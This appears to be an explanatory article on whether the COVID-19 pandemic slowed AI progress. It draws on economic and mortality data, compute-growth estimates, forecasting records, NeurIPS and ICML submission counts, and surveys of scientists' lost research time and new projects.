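# AI progress during the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of whether a crisis slows AI

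## What was the crisis, and why is it used as a test of AI slowdown?

The COVID-19 pandemic was a worldwide outbreak of a respiratory disease first detected in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Over the next three years it killed millions of people, and governments closed workplaces, schools and borders to contain it. Because it did not damage laboratories, data centres or chip factories, the pandemic is the closest thing on record to a test of whether a worldwide emergency that leaves equipment intact slows progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

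People disagree about whether a catastrophe would help or hurt AI safety work, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Its technical core is alignment, which means making AI pursue what its developers intend. Some expect a catastrophe to give safety work more time by slowing capabilities work, the research, engineering and spending that increase what AI systems can do. One commenter in *Preserving and continuing alignment research*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argued this because capabilities work needs more capital. Others expect the small field of safety research to suffer first. Researchers can't cause a crisis to test this, but the pandemic is a recent one with good records.

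### The phases of the pandemic

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. It announced the end of the emergency on 5 May 2023, 1,221 days after learning of the cases in Wuhan (WHO 2023). The European Union's disease-control agency dates the pandemic itself from 11 March 2020 (ECDC, *COVID-19 pandemic 2020-2022*). These dates matter less for AI than the changes in how people worked, what they could buy and what it cost to borrow.

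China shut down first, in January and February 2020, and much of the rest of the world followed in March. The ILO (2021), the United Nations' labour agency, estimates that in April 41 per cent of the world's workers lived in countries that had closed all but essential workplaces across the whole economy. In the second quarter, working hours were 18.2 per cent below their level in the last quarter of 2019. The gap shrank to 7.2 per cent in the third quarter and 4.6 per cent in the fourth.

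From late 2020 to the end of 2021, restrictions came and went with the waves of infection. The IMF described a stop-go recovery in which many countries had to bring restrictions back. The International Labour Organization reported that at the start of 2021, 93 per cent of workers still lived in countries with some form of workplace closure, but fewer than 3 per cent lived under economy-wide orders, because most closures now applied to particular regions or industries. The economic problems also changed, as demand for goods recovered faster than factories and ports could meet it. Container ships waited for days or weeks outside American harbours, and carmakers and electronics firms ran short of chips.

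Most rich countries reopened in 2022. Germany, France and Britain dropped most of their pandemic measures that year, as the reporters Cheng and Keaten noted in 2023, while China kept strict controls until December. Inflation was also high (8.3 per cent in the US in April 2022), and central banks were raising interest rates. The US Federal Reserve lifted its main rate from near zero in March to above 4 per cent in December. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added a food and energy shock. Developments in AI in 2022 therefore have several possible causes besides the virus.

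### The size of the shock

World output grew by 3.0 per cent in 2019, fell by 2.7 per cent in 2020, and then grew by 6.7 per cent in 2021 and 3.8 per cent in 2022, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The fall in 2020 understates the loss, because output would normally have risen. In January 2020 the IMF forecast growth of 3.3 per cent for that year and 3.4 per cent for the next. That expected path is a counterfactual trend, meaning the course a measure would have taken without the pandemic. Analysts estimate such trends from earlier years or from a group that the pandemic affected less.

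Forecasters expected world output in 2021 to be 1.033 × 1.034 ≈ 1.068 times its 2019 level, but it was only 0.973 × 1.067 ≈ 1.038 times that level. The world economy was thus about 2.8 per cent smaller than expected, a gap equal to roughly ten months of growth at 3.4 per cent a year. This is the delay, meaning how much later a measure reaches a given level than it would have on the counterfactual trend. It provides a rough yardstick for judging whether AI fell behind by a similar amount.

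IMF staff estimated in 2021 that the economic contraction could have been three times as large if governments had not provided extraordinary policy support, though they conceded that the figure was hard to determine precisely.

The losses were also uneven, and the places most important to AI were only lightly affected. Output fell by 10.0 per cent in the United Kingdom and 5.8 per cent in India, but by only 2.1 per cent in the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies. China's economy grew by 2.3 per cent. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, grew by 3.4 per cent, faster than in 2019.

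The shock looks larger when measured in working time. The ILO estimates that the world lost 8.8 per cent of its working hours in 2020 relative to the last quarter of 2019, equal to the work of 255 million full-time employees, assuming a 48-hour week. The loss was about four times that of 2009, the worst year of the global financial crisis. Roughly half of it came from people who lost or left their jobs, and half from people who kept their jobs but worked fewer hours or none. The effects were again uneven across industries. Restaurants, hotels, shops and building sites lost workers, while employment in information and communication grew.

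Counting the dead is harder, since many countries tested few people and registered deaths poorly. WHO therefore relies on excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gives that total for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), which uses improved methods, puts the total at 22.1 million by the end of 2023, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. It estimates that deaths were 6.2 per cent above the expected level in 2020 and 17.9 per cent above in 2021, when the excess was 10.4 million. The percentages imply about 3.5 million excess deaths in 2020, so the revised total for the first two years is close to 14 million, slightly below the older estimate. Over the four years, the pandemic killed about three in every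 thousand people, most of them old.

Output grew fastest in 2021, the deadliest year. Deaths are a poor guide to how much a pandemic disrupts work, and any slowdown in AI may not have come when deaths were highest.

### What "severe but non-destructive" means

A severe but non-destructive crisis disrupts lives, work and trade worldwide but leaves most people alive and most equipment, factories and records intact. COVID-19 was such a crisis because it disrupted nearly every country, but more than 99 per cent of people survived, and a chip factory that closed in February could reopen in March with the same machines.

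A large nuclear war falls outside the definition. It would destroy cities along with the laboratories, power stations and data centres in and around them, and the loss of industry would spread through trade to countries that no missile had hit. AI progress might then stop for lack of electricity, and the experience of 2020 is not evidence about that situation. The number of deaths does not determine whether a crisis fits the definition. A conventional war over Taiwan might kill fewer people than COVID-19 did and still not fit if it wrecked the island's chip factories. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) treats wars, pandemics and economic depressions as separate ways in which AI progress could be disrupted, and gives odds for each.

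It is unclear whether a pandemic that kills a tenth of working-age adults would count as a non-destructive crisis. It fits the wording, since nine in ten of them survive and the virus breaks no machines. But about five billion people are of working age, so such a disease would kill some 500 million, at least sixty times the toll of COVID-19 in that age group on WHO's figures. Many more would fall ill or refuse to leave home. Power grids, water systems and chip factories depend on fairly small crews with specialised skills, and their equipment soon breaks down without maintenance. Whether the crisis remained non-destructive would therefore depend on whether those crews kept coming to work. They faced nothing close to this scale of death and illness during COVID-19, so it is weak evidence about such a pandemic.

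### What AI progress is made from

AI progress depends on five main inputs: researchers, ideas, training compute, money and data. A crisis can affect all five, but through different mechanisms and at different speeds.

Researchers and engineers design AI models, write the code that trains them and fix failed training runs. A pandemic disrupts their work through illness, closed offices and schools, and borders that foreign students and recruits cannot cross. But much of the work needs only a laptop and a connection to a distant data centre, so they lose less when their building closes than biologists who need a laboratory.

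Ideas here are methods that get more out of the same resources, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's large language models. Researchers share most of their methods online, as papers and code, and could keep doing so during lockdowns. But lockdowns did interrupt the chance conversations, at conferences or in corridors, where some ideas start. Any resulting loss of ideas would be slow to appear and hard to prove, because there is no record of papers that nobody thought of writing.

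Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These operations run on AI accelerators, which are chips built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's V100 and A100 or Google's TPUs. Hundreds or thousands of them work together. A crisis can close the factories that make these chips, hold up shipments, keep technicians out of data centres or cut off the power. Chips already installed keep running when a factory closes, so a closure in one year would mainly hold back the next year's models.

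A crisis also affects the money that pays for all of this, though even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A recession shrinks company revenues and frightens investors, but it also leads governments to spend and central banks to cut interest rates. Low rates tend to draw investment towards technology companies, and the rise in rates during 2022 had the opposite effect.

Data are the text, images and recordings that models learn from. In 2020 the largest language models learned mostly from web text, which remained available during lockdowns and which people kept adding to from home. Lockdowns were more likely to disrupt data collection that had to be done in person, such as test drives or robot trials.

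The inputs can only partly replace one another. A company with plenty of cash has to wait if there are no chips to buy, and so does one with idle chips but nobody to write the software. A crisis can therefore slow AI by disrupting just one of the five. Safety work uses the same inputs but relies more on people and donors' grants and less on compute, so the same crisis could affect it quite differently.

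### AI at the start of 2020

Only a few companies trained the largest models when the pandemic began, including Google and its sister company DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook and Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of training runs, defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The best-known frontier model of 2020 was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in May. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP on V100 chips. Record training runs cost millions of dollars at the time, and outside estimates put the cost of GPT-3's at roughly $5 million.

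The industry around these models was small too. *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts private AI investment in the United States, the largest recipient, at just over $23 billion in 2020. Few members of the public had typed a question to a large language model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of the period. A record training run was a minor expense for the richest companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $162 billion in 2019, so a run at GPT-3's price would have cost it about 15 minutes of revenue.

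## How could a slowdown be recognised?

Recognising a slowdown means comparing AI's growth during the pandemic with the growth that would have happened without it. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, puts the rise in AI journal papers from 2019 to 2020 at 34.5 per cent. This doesn't settle whether the pandemic slowed AI, because the field was already growing fast. The rise was a marked slowdown if papers would otherwise have increased by 50 per cent, but a speed-up if they would have increased by only 20 per cent.

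Even if the number of AI papers grew faster than usual, the reason might have little to do with AI. Academics in general submitted more papers in 2020. A post on an American Mathematical Society blog cites a 25 per cent rise in submissions to Elsevier's subscription journals in the first nine months of that year.

### A test from July 2020

Tim Hwang, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a way to track the pandemic's effect as it unfolded. *The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field* (Hwang, 2020) described three scenarios for machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and linked each to indicators that could be counted.

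- **A new AI "winter".** Good economic times had paid for speculative research and a heated job market, and a recession would end both. The signs would be fewer AI publications, fewer pairs of researchers writing together for the first time, and fewer job postings for machine-learning roles.
- **A reshuffled research agenda.** Total output would hold roughly steady while tighter budgets pushed researchers towards different problems. Hwang proposed to watch the share of papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the share on fairness, and corporate press releases about AI ethics.
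- **An AI "spring".** Demand would rise as governments used machine learning to trace the virus and look for treatments, and as businesses automated to protect themselves against later outbreaks. Publications, job postings and the money raised by AI companies would all go up.

Hwang's scheme refers to "increases" and "decreases" without giving a baseline. In a field that grows every year, publications and job postings would normally go up, so an ordinary year would look like a spring. The list also has no measure of the compute used for the largest models or of AI safety work, which is related to fairness and ethics but distinct from them.

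Hwang's colleagues at CSET addressed the missing baseline by comparing each measure with a projection from its own history. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain the method in *Future Indices*. They divided the gap between the value and the projection by the width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval, so that a given gap counts for more in a steady series than in an erratic one. American trade with China in 2019, for instance, was $109 billion below the projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, which gives a "trend departure" of about 1.5. The team also ran Foretell, a website where about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted measures of this kind. In the autumn of 2020 the forecasters expected the pandemic to change where programmers worked far more than how many machine-learning specialists employers wanted. They predicted a departure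 of 5.2 for remote software jobs, compared with 0 for machine-learning job postings and 0.3 for fundraising by private technology companies.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021), which later took over Foretell, archived the forecasts and outcomes. The table combines its figures for arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, with those from *How many U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills will be published* (2021) and *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise between July 1* (2021). The percentages are the chances forecasters gave each range.

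| Measure | Period | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers on arXiv | Jul–Sep 2020 | mean 10,793 | 10,808 |
| AI papers on arXiv | Jul–Dec 2021 | likeliest range 30,000–32,000 (34%) | under 26,000 (1%) |
| US job postings requiring machine learning | Jul–Sep 2020 | median 37,271 | 39,364 |
| US job postings requiring machine learning | Jul–Dec 2021 | likeliest range 90,000–110,000 (38%) | over 130,000 (9%) |
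| Money raised by private US tech companies | Jul–Dec 2020 | mean $73.7 billion | $59.0 billion |
| Money raised by private US tech companies | Jul–Dec 2021 | likeliest range $60–80 billion (46%) | over $100 billion (6%) |

Papers were far below the forecasts for 2021, while jobs and money were far above them. The number of papers may still have grown. Half a year at the pace of summer 2020 would have produced about 21,600 papers, so a total just under 26,000 would be a rise of a fifth. The money measure is also broader than the one Hwang wanted, since it covers all private technology companies, not only those working on AI.

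### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual trend

The simplest method is to extend the earlier trend, which works best where growth has been steady. Paper counts look promising. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, analysed 60 years of abstracts and found that AI publications in both countries grew very regularly for decades. But they also found that China's growth slowed once it had caught up with the United States. They wrote before the pandemic, so their finding shows that growth can slow without a crisis.

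The result also depends on which data the analyst extends. Using only models released between 2010 and June 2020, Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models (those that were widely cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised test) and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Over two years, the lower rate multiplies compute by 10 and the higher one by 48. Epoch AI favours the interpretation that frontier growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018, well before the pandemic. An analyst who missed that change and projected growth of 6.9 times a year from mid-2020 would have found the frontier about six months behind the projection by mid-2022, for reasons unrelated to the pandemic.

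Another approach is to compare groups that the pandemic hit to different degrees. The effect is then the change in the harder-hit group minus the change in the other. One could compare fields of science, because researchers who needed laboratories lost much more working time than those in computer science or mathematics, according to work reviewed in *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 on STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) researchers*. One could also compare AI employers with and without ample cash, because Campello, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan found in *Corporate Hiring Under COVID-19* that firms short of finance cut their hiring of skilled staff the most.

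This method misses any harm that both groups share. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers in nearly all fields cut back on new projects to a similar extent, so the harm may have been widely shared. If AI researchers and chemists both start a third fewer projects, subtracting one change from the other gives zero. Frontier AI has hardly any comparison group, because the pandemic reached all the leading companies within weeks.

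The remaining option is to compare outcomes with forecasts. Forecasters can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new generation of chips or a trend that is already flattening. But only forecasts made before the pandemic show what people expected without it. Foretell's forecasters made their predictions from mid-2020 onwards and had already allowed for the virus, so their errors reflect only the later effects they didn't expect, not the pandemic's total effect.

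Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined forecasts on AI questions that the forecasting site Metaculus asked in late 2019 and early 2020. By mid-2023, 34 of the questions had an answer, and the forecasts did not lean towards overestimating or underestimating progress. This is mild evidence against a large slowdown, but there are too few questions to split by subject, and forecasters answered some of them after the first outbreaks. In a separate, larger tournament, forecasters overestimated growth in compute and paper counts and underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Prieto doubts that the overestimates are very informative about AI, because one of the compute measures was mainly about supercomputers for scientific simulation and paper counts over six months depend on conference deadlines.

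Forecasters also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to any crisis. The RAND Forecasting Initiative kept its question on funding in late 2020 open until 7 December, more than five months into the six-month period it covered, and the mean forecast was still 25 per cent too high. Forecasters can do much better when a series is smooth. In the autumn of 2019, the median forecast on Metaculus (2019) was about 27,400 AI papers on arXiv for that year, and the result was 27,050. Even so, with most of the year over, forecasters gave only even odds that the total would fall within about 9 per cent of their median.

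### When the effects would appear

Research takes time, so the output of 2020 mostly reflects work from before the shutdowns. OpenAI released GPT-3 less than three months after the pandemic began, but had done most of the work on it before the pandemic started. Researchers who published papers that summer had planned their experiments, and often finished them, before their offices closed. The strong output of 2020 is therefore weak evidence that the pandemic did not harm AI progress.

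Gao and colleagues show how a loss of research can stay hidden. In April 2020 and January 2021 they surveyed scientists who lead research groups in the United States and Europe, and received 6,982 responses. Working time was down by about 14 per cent at the first survey and 4 per cent at the second. But among scientists who did no research on COVID-19, the losses in 2020 were larger at earlier stages of the work. They had 9 per cent fewer publications than in 2019, 15 per cent fewer submissions and 36 per cent fewer new projects. The drop in new projects amounts to about one per scientist, out of roughly three in a normal year. Gao and colleagues warn that the effect might not appear in the publication record for years.

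They also measured something close to one of Hwang's proposed signs of a winter. In a database of 9.5 million articles and preprints from across science, the share of author pairs who had not written together before fell by about 5 per cent in 2020 on papers unrelated to COVID-19, with a larger fall in the second half of the year than in the first. The survey is limited evidence about AI because the respondents chose to take part, reported on themselves and worked mostly outside the companies that train frontier models. AI papers also tend to appear faster than papers in most other sciences, so a gap in new projects should show up sooner in AI.

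A slowdown would also take time to show in large models, because a company has to order chips, wait for them, install them and then train for weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a building time of about two years for today's largest data centres, which draw a gigawatt of power. The clusters of 2020 were far smaller and presumably quicker to set up, but a delivery missed that spring would still have affected models released in 2021 or later. The years to check for a slowdown in both papers and models are therefore 2021 onwards.

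Late data can also make AI progress appear to slow. One of Foretell's questions, *What will the ratio of AI publications to machine learning research job postings be* (2020), compares AI papers with research vacancies at five large technology companies. The ratio for 2019 was 0.57 when calculated only from data available during that year, but 0.73 once late entries were included. Someone who compared an early count for 2020 with a complete one for 2019 could therefore mistake a database backlog for a real drop. Paper counts can also mislead because, as the same question notes, a company that becomes more secretive publishes less without doing less research.

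### How short a delay would be visible?

If training compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a delay of d years leaves it lower than expected by a factor of g^d. Epoch AI puts g at 4.2, so a three-month delay would lower compute by a factor of 4.2^0.25 ≈ 1.4, and a six-month delay by 4.2^0.5 ≈ 2.05. If AI had fallen ten months behind, as the world economy did, compute would have been lower than expected by a factor of 3.3.

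These gaps would be large in most statistics, but estimates of training compute are rough. Developers often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades these estimates by their 90 per cent confidence intervals, which extend by a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one, such as that for GPT-4.

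Dividing the logarithm of the error by the logarithm of g converts the error into months or years of growth. An error of a factor of 3 corresponds to log 3 / log 4.2 ≈ 0.77 years, or about nine months. A factor of 10 corresponds to 19 months, and a factor of 31 to 29 months. A single model therefore cannot reveal a delay of less than about nine months, even when its developer has published all the details.

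Averaging estimates for several models reduces the error, because independent errors partly cancel. With ten "confident" estimates, the error falls from nine months to about three. The trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for g runs from 3.6 to 4.9, which over two years adds an error of about two and a half months either way, for a combined error of about four. The real limit must be higher, because record models appear at irregular intervals and estimates for different models share assumptions, for example about how much of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves, so their errors don't cancel fully. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the shortest delay we could detect from compute data, and a delay that companies soon made up would be even harder to find.

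Paper counts are more exact, but they grow more slowly, so a delay changes them less. If papers normally increase by 25 per cent a year, a three-month delay lowers the count by about 5 per cent, well within the 9 per cent margin that Metaculus forecasters allowed in the last normal year.

### Other shocks of the same years

Waiting for delayed effects creates a further difficulty, because other events in the meantime could have hidden a slowdown. GPT-3 gave companies strong evidence that bigger language models would be better, and so a reason to spend more regardless of the pandemic. Interest rates near zero made that money easy to raise. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2021* (2022) reports record venture investment worldwide in 2021, in both value and number of deals, so AI start-ups would probably have raised more that year even if investors had no special interest in AI.

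A slowdown caused by another event, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022, could be mistaken for a delayed effect of the pandemic. During the cryptocurrency boom of 2020 and 2021, people bought graphics cards in bulk to earn digital coins, which worsened a chip shortage. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so any slowdown at Chinese laboratories after that date would have an obvious alternative explanation.

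Central banks cut interest rates because of the pandemic, so the cuts are part of what this crisis did to AI. They are a confounder when asking what a future crisis would do, because governments might not respond in the same way or be able to afford it. A slowdown between early 2021 and early 2022 would have the fewest rival explanations. That period was late enough for many delayed effects to appear and came before the rate rises and export controls. However, it was also the height of the cryptocurrency boom and the rush of venture capital.

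## Did AI research output fall?

AI researchers published more papers in 2020 than in 2019 by nearly every count. Growth then slowed in 2021 and 2022, about when delayed effects of the pandemic should have appeared. The pandemic probably caused some of that slowdown, but the field had also been growing too fast to sustain, and the available counts are too uncertain to show how much each cause contributed.

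### Papers and attendance in 2020

The number of AI journal papers rose by 34.5 per cent in 2020, compared with 19.6 per cent in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021). Academics in general wrote more that year, but AI's share of all journal papers still rose by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.03 points a year over the previous five years. However, journals are slow to publish, so much of this work was done before the pandemic.

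Papers on arXiv appear much sooner, and they give a less favourable picture. The number of AI papers there rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, an average of 45 per cent a year. Growth in 2020 must have been below that average, because robotics, the fastest-growing category Stanford HAI counted, grew by only 35.8 per cent. Growth rates usually decline as a field gets bigger, so this isn't evidence that the virus did harm, but the record number of papers in 2020 is compatible with a modest slowdown.

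Attendance at nine major AI conferences almost doubled in 2020, when nearly all of them moved online. Attending required no flight or visa, and organisers reported that more researchers joined from around the world. But the figures are hard to compare with those of earlier years. IROS, a robotics conference, let people watch its talks for up to three months, which inflated its total. Attendance measures interest in AI research, and is a poor measure of how much research people were doing.

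### Conference submissions from 2018 to 2023

Conference submissions are a better measure of effort, because AI researchers present much of their most important work at conferences and the deadlines fall on known dates. NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest machine learning conferences. The table shows how many papers each received, according to its organisers, and the change from the year before.

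| Year | NeurIPS | Change | ICML | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,856 | | 2,473 | |
| 2019 | 6,743 | +39% | 3,424 | +38% |
| 2020 | 9,467 | +40% | 4,990 | +46% |
| 2021 | 9,122 | −4% | 5,513 | +10% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | +14% | 5,630 | +2% |
| 2023 | 12,343 | +19% | 6,538 | +16% |

Combined submissions to the two conferences doubled between 2018 and 2020, then rose by only 11 per cent over the next two years before growth recovered in 2023. The timing fits a delayed effect of the pandemic. Authors sent their papers to ICML 2020 in early February, before most countries had locked down, and that year brought the largest increase in the table. The only fall came at NeurIPS 2021, whose deadline was in late May. Authors would have done most of the work for those papers between the summer of 2020 and the spring of 2021.

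The arXiv counts from Foretell also fit this pattern. They rose by about a fifth between the summer of 2020 and late 2021, which is slow for a field that had been growing by 45 per cent a year.

The apparent delay depends almost entirely on the baseline. If the normal growth rate was 20 per cent a year, close to the average for these two conferences from 2018 to 2023, they should have received about 20,800 papers in 2022, starting from the 2020 total of 14,457. They received 16,041, a level the trend would have reached about 17 months earlier. Starting from the 2018 total, the same growth rate gives only about 15,200 papers in 2022, fewer than the conferences received. By that baseline, there was no shortfall in 2022, and the 2020 total was unusually high.

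Submissions in 2020 may have been unusually high because researchers stuck at home wrote up old results or submitted drafts early, moving papers from 2021 into 2020. That can explain part of the jump at NeurIPS, but hardly the one at ICML, whose deadline came too soon. The simpler explanation for the later slowdown is that a boom was ending. If submissions had kept growing at 40 per cent a year, NeurIPS would have received about 26,000 papers in 2023, and the numbers of new doctoral students and reviewers were growing much more slowly. A reasonable reading is that growth would have slowed anyway and that the pandemic made the slowdown earlier or sharper, with perhaps a few months of growth lost.

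### Why the wider counts disagree

Stanford HAI's broader counts of AI publications do not settle whether output fell, because their data and methods have changed repeatedly. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* switched to data from CSET, covered only papers in English, and warned that late records might make the figure for 2021 too low. The 2023 edition added papers in Chinese. For the 2024 edition, CSET changed its sources and its way of classifying papers. That edition describes the resulting differences as slight in a footnote, although the total for 2021 had halved.

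| Edition | All AI publications in 2021 | Conference papers in 2021 | Trend in conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2022 | 334,497 | about 71,900 | falling since 2018 |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | about 496,000 | 85,094 | 20.4% below the 2019 peak |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | about 240,000 | 31,629 | 39% above 2020 |

The 2023 edition shows AI conference papers falling by a fifth during the pandemic, while the 2024 edition shows them growing rapidly. Neither trend closely resembles the one in submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, perhaps because the wider counts include hundreds of smaller meetings, some of which were cancelled in 2020.

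Growth rates within a single edition are safer to use than comparisons between editions, and they also point to a slowdown. The number of AI journal papers grew by 14.8 per cent in 2021, according to the 2023 edition, and by 4.5 per cent in 2022, according to the 2024 edition. The total number of AI publications grew by 1.1 per cent in 2022, compared with an average of about 9 per cent a year since 2010. If these figures are right, that weak year put output about ten months behind its trend.

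Part of the weak growth in 2022 may come from how CSET sorted its records. In the same data, journal papers rose by about 10,000 that year and conference papers by about 9,500, yet the total rose by fewer than 3,000. Either some other type of publication must have dropped steeply, or CSET must have listed more papers under two types at once. Growth was also fairly slow after the pandemic had ended. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a different database and covers only computer science, reports that AI publications rose by 6.3 per cent in 2024, to about 258,000. This makes it more likely that the field was maturing in the early 2020s and less likely that the virus was holding it back.

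The pandemic may have damaged collaboration between American and Chinese researchers. The number of papers with authors in both countries had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but Stanford HAI found that it grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, the smallest rise in the series. Closed borders kept researchers in the two countries from visiting each other, but political tension between their governments was also rising, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the pandemic alone.

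### How much research time did scientists lose?

Counts of papers cannot show how much work went into them or what researchers put off, but surveys can give a better idea. For *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020) emailed about 480,000 researchers in the United States and Europe in mid-April 2020. They analysed the answers of 4,535 principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects. Gao and colleagues later compared this survey with a second one.

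Most of the working time these scientists lost was research time, which fell by 24.4 per cent on average, while their teaching hours hardly changed. The change in research time varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents were doing more research than before.

Research time fell by 30 to 40 per cent in laboratory fields such as chemistry and biology. Computer science was among the least affected, along with mathematics, statistics and economics. Myers and colleagues report up to a fourfold difference between fields, which suggests the least affected lost about a tenth of their research time.

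But a scientist's field mattered less than their situation at home. Having a child under five was associated with an extra 15.8 per cent loss of research time, after allowing for field and other characteristics. Women lost 4.2 per cent more than men in similar circumstances. Building closures made little difference. AI researchers could work from a laptop, but that did not help much if they were also caring for a young child.

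Like the later survey, this one relied on volunteers and missed the companies training the largest AI models. About 1.6 per cent of the people contacted responded, partly because spam filters caught many invitations. Myers and colleagues also left out doctoral students, who do much of the hands-on work in academic AI and are less likely to have children.

### Fewer new projects

Scientists had regained most of their lost time by January 2021, but new projects had not recovered to the same extent. In the follow-up survey by Gao and colleagues, 27 per cent of scientists reported starting no new projects in 2020, up from 9 per cent in 2019. The third of respondents who worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change in their output or new projects, so nearly all of the decline was among the other respondents.

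Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) describe the second survey in *Loss of New Ideas*, an earlier version of the same study. They sent it to 240,000 addresses and used 2,447 of the replies. To check that respondents remembered their output correctly, they matched most of them to a publication database and found that their answers agreed fairly well with the records.

The database also shows that total output can rise while typical researchers publish less. Scientists published more papers in 2020 than in 2019, even after Gao and colleagues removed every paper about COVID-19. But among scientists who stayed out of COVID-19 research, those who had published every year from 2015 to 2019 published slightly fewer papers each. The extra papers came from other people, including newcomers. AI had more newcomers than most fields, so a growing supply of students could keep the number of AI papers rising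 even if every experienced researcher was getting less done.

The two surveys' results for computer science seem to conflict. In one, computer scientists lost relatively little research time. In the other, Gao and colleagues found that new projects declined by similar amounts across fields, and only biochemists stood out. If that is right, lost laboratory access was not the main reason for the decline. Gao and colleagues suggest causes that all fields shared, such as stress, heavier teaching and lack of face-to-face contact.

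The finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because the second survey divided its respondents among 20 fields, an average of about 120 in each. With so few people per field and such large differences between individuals, the analysis could have missed a moderate advantage for computer scientists. Academic AI researchers plausibly started about a third fewer projects in 2020, but this has not been established. A drop of that size would be enough to explain the weak conference submissions of 2021. It would matter less for progress if researchers mostly dropped their least promising ideas, but neither survey measured how good the missing projects were.

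### Remote work and new ideas

Several large studies have found that remote work moderately reduces collaboration or creativity, as we would expect if the lack of contact was to blame.

The study closest to the AI industry is *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2021), by Yang and colleagues. They analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some had already worked remotely before the pandemic and served as a comparison group, which helped separate the effect of remote work from the other effects of the crisis. Working from home cut the share of time that employees spent collaborating with people outside their usual group by about 25 per cent. Their networks also became more fixed, with fewer new contacts. However, most of the employees did not work on AI, and the data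 on their communication do not measure what they invented.

In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Brucks and Levav put 602 people into pairs and asked each pair to think of new uses for an everyday object, either in the same room or by video. Pairs in the same room produced 16.8 ideas on average and pairs on video 14.7. The in-person pairs also had more ideas that judges rated as creative. An experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company gave similar results. Brucks and Levav think video pairs had fewer ideas because people on a video call keep their eyes on the screen, which narrows their attention. Video pairs were no worse at choosing the best of their ideas.

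In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu compared teams in one place with teams spread over several, using about 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. Remote teams were less likely to produce work that replaced what came before it, and their members did less of the conceptual work together. However, teams that choose to work remotely may differ from others in many ways, and most of the data come from before cheap video calls and shared code.

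These results probably apply to AI researchers to some extent, since they too get ideas from colleagues. But a tenth fewer ideas in a brainstorming session does not necessarily mean a tenth less progress. Testing an idea in AI often takes many more resources than coming up with it, so researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. Testing, which means writing code, running experiments and comparing results, also moves online more easily than brainstorming does.

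There was clearly no general shortage of important AI ideas during the pandemic. In January 2022, researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a language model's answers by getting it to write out its reasoning step by step. Two months later, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been training large language models on too little data for their size. Both teams did this work after nearly two years of disrupted office life. Nobody can know, though, which other ideas would have appeared in a normal year.

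### AI research on COVID-19

The pandemic could also have slowed AI by drawing researchers into work on the virus. In *Questioning the impact of AI and interdisciplinarity in science*, Abbonato, Bianchini and colleagues (2023) found that a large open collection of COVID-19 research included more than 10,000 papers involving AI. Such papers were a marginal part of the collection until the summer of 2020, but their share then grew steadily to nearly 7 per cent by July 2021. The most common use of AI was in medical imaging, mainly for detecting signs of the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans.

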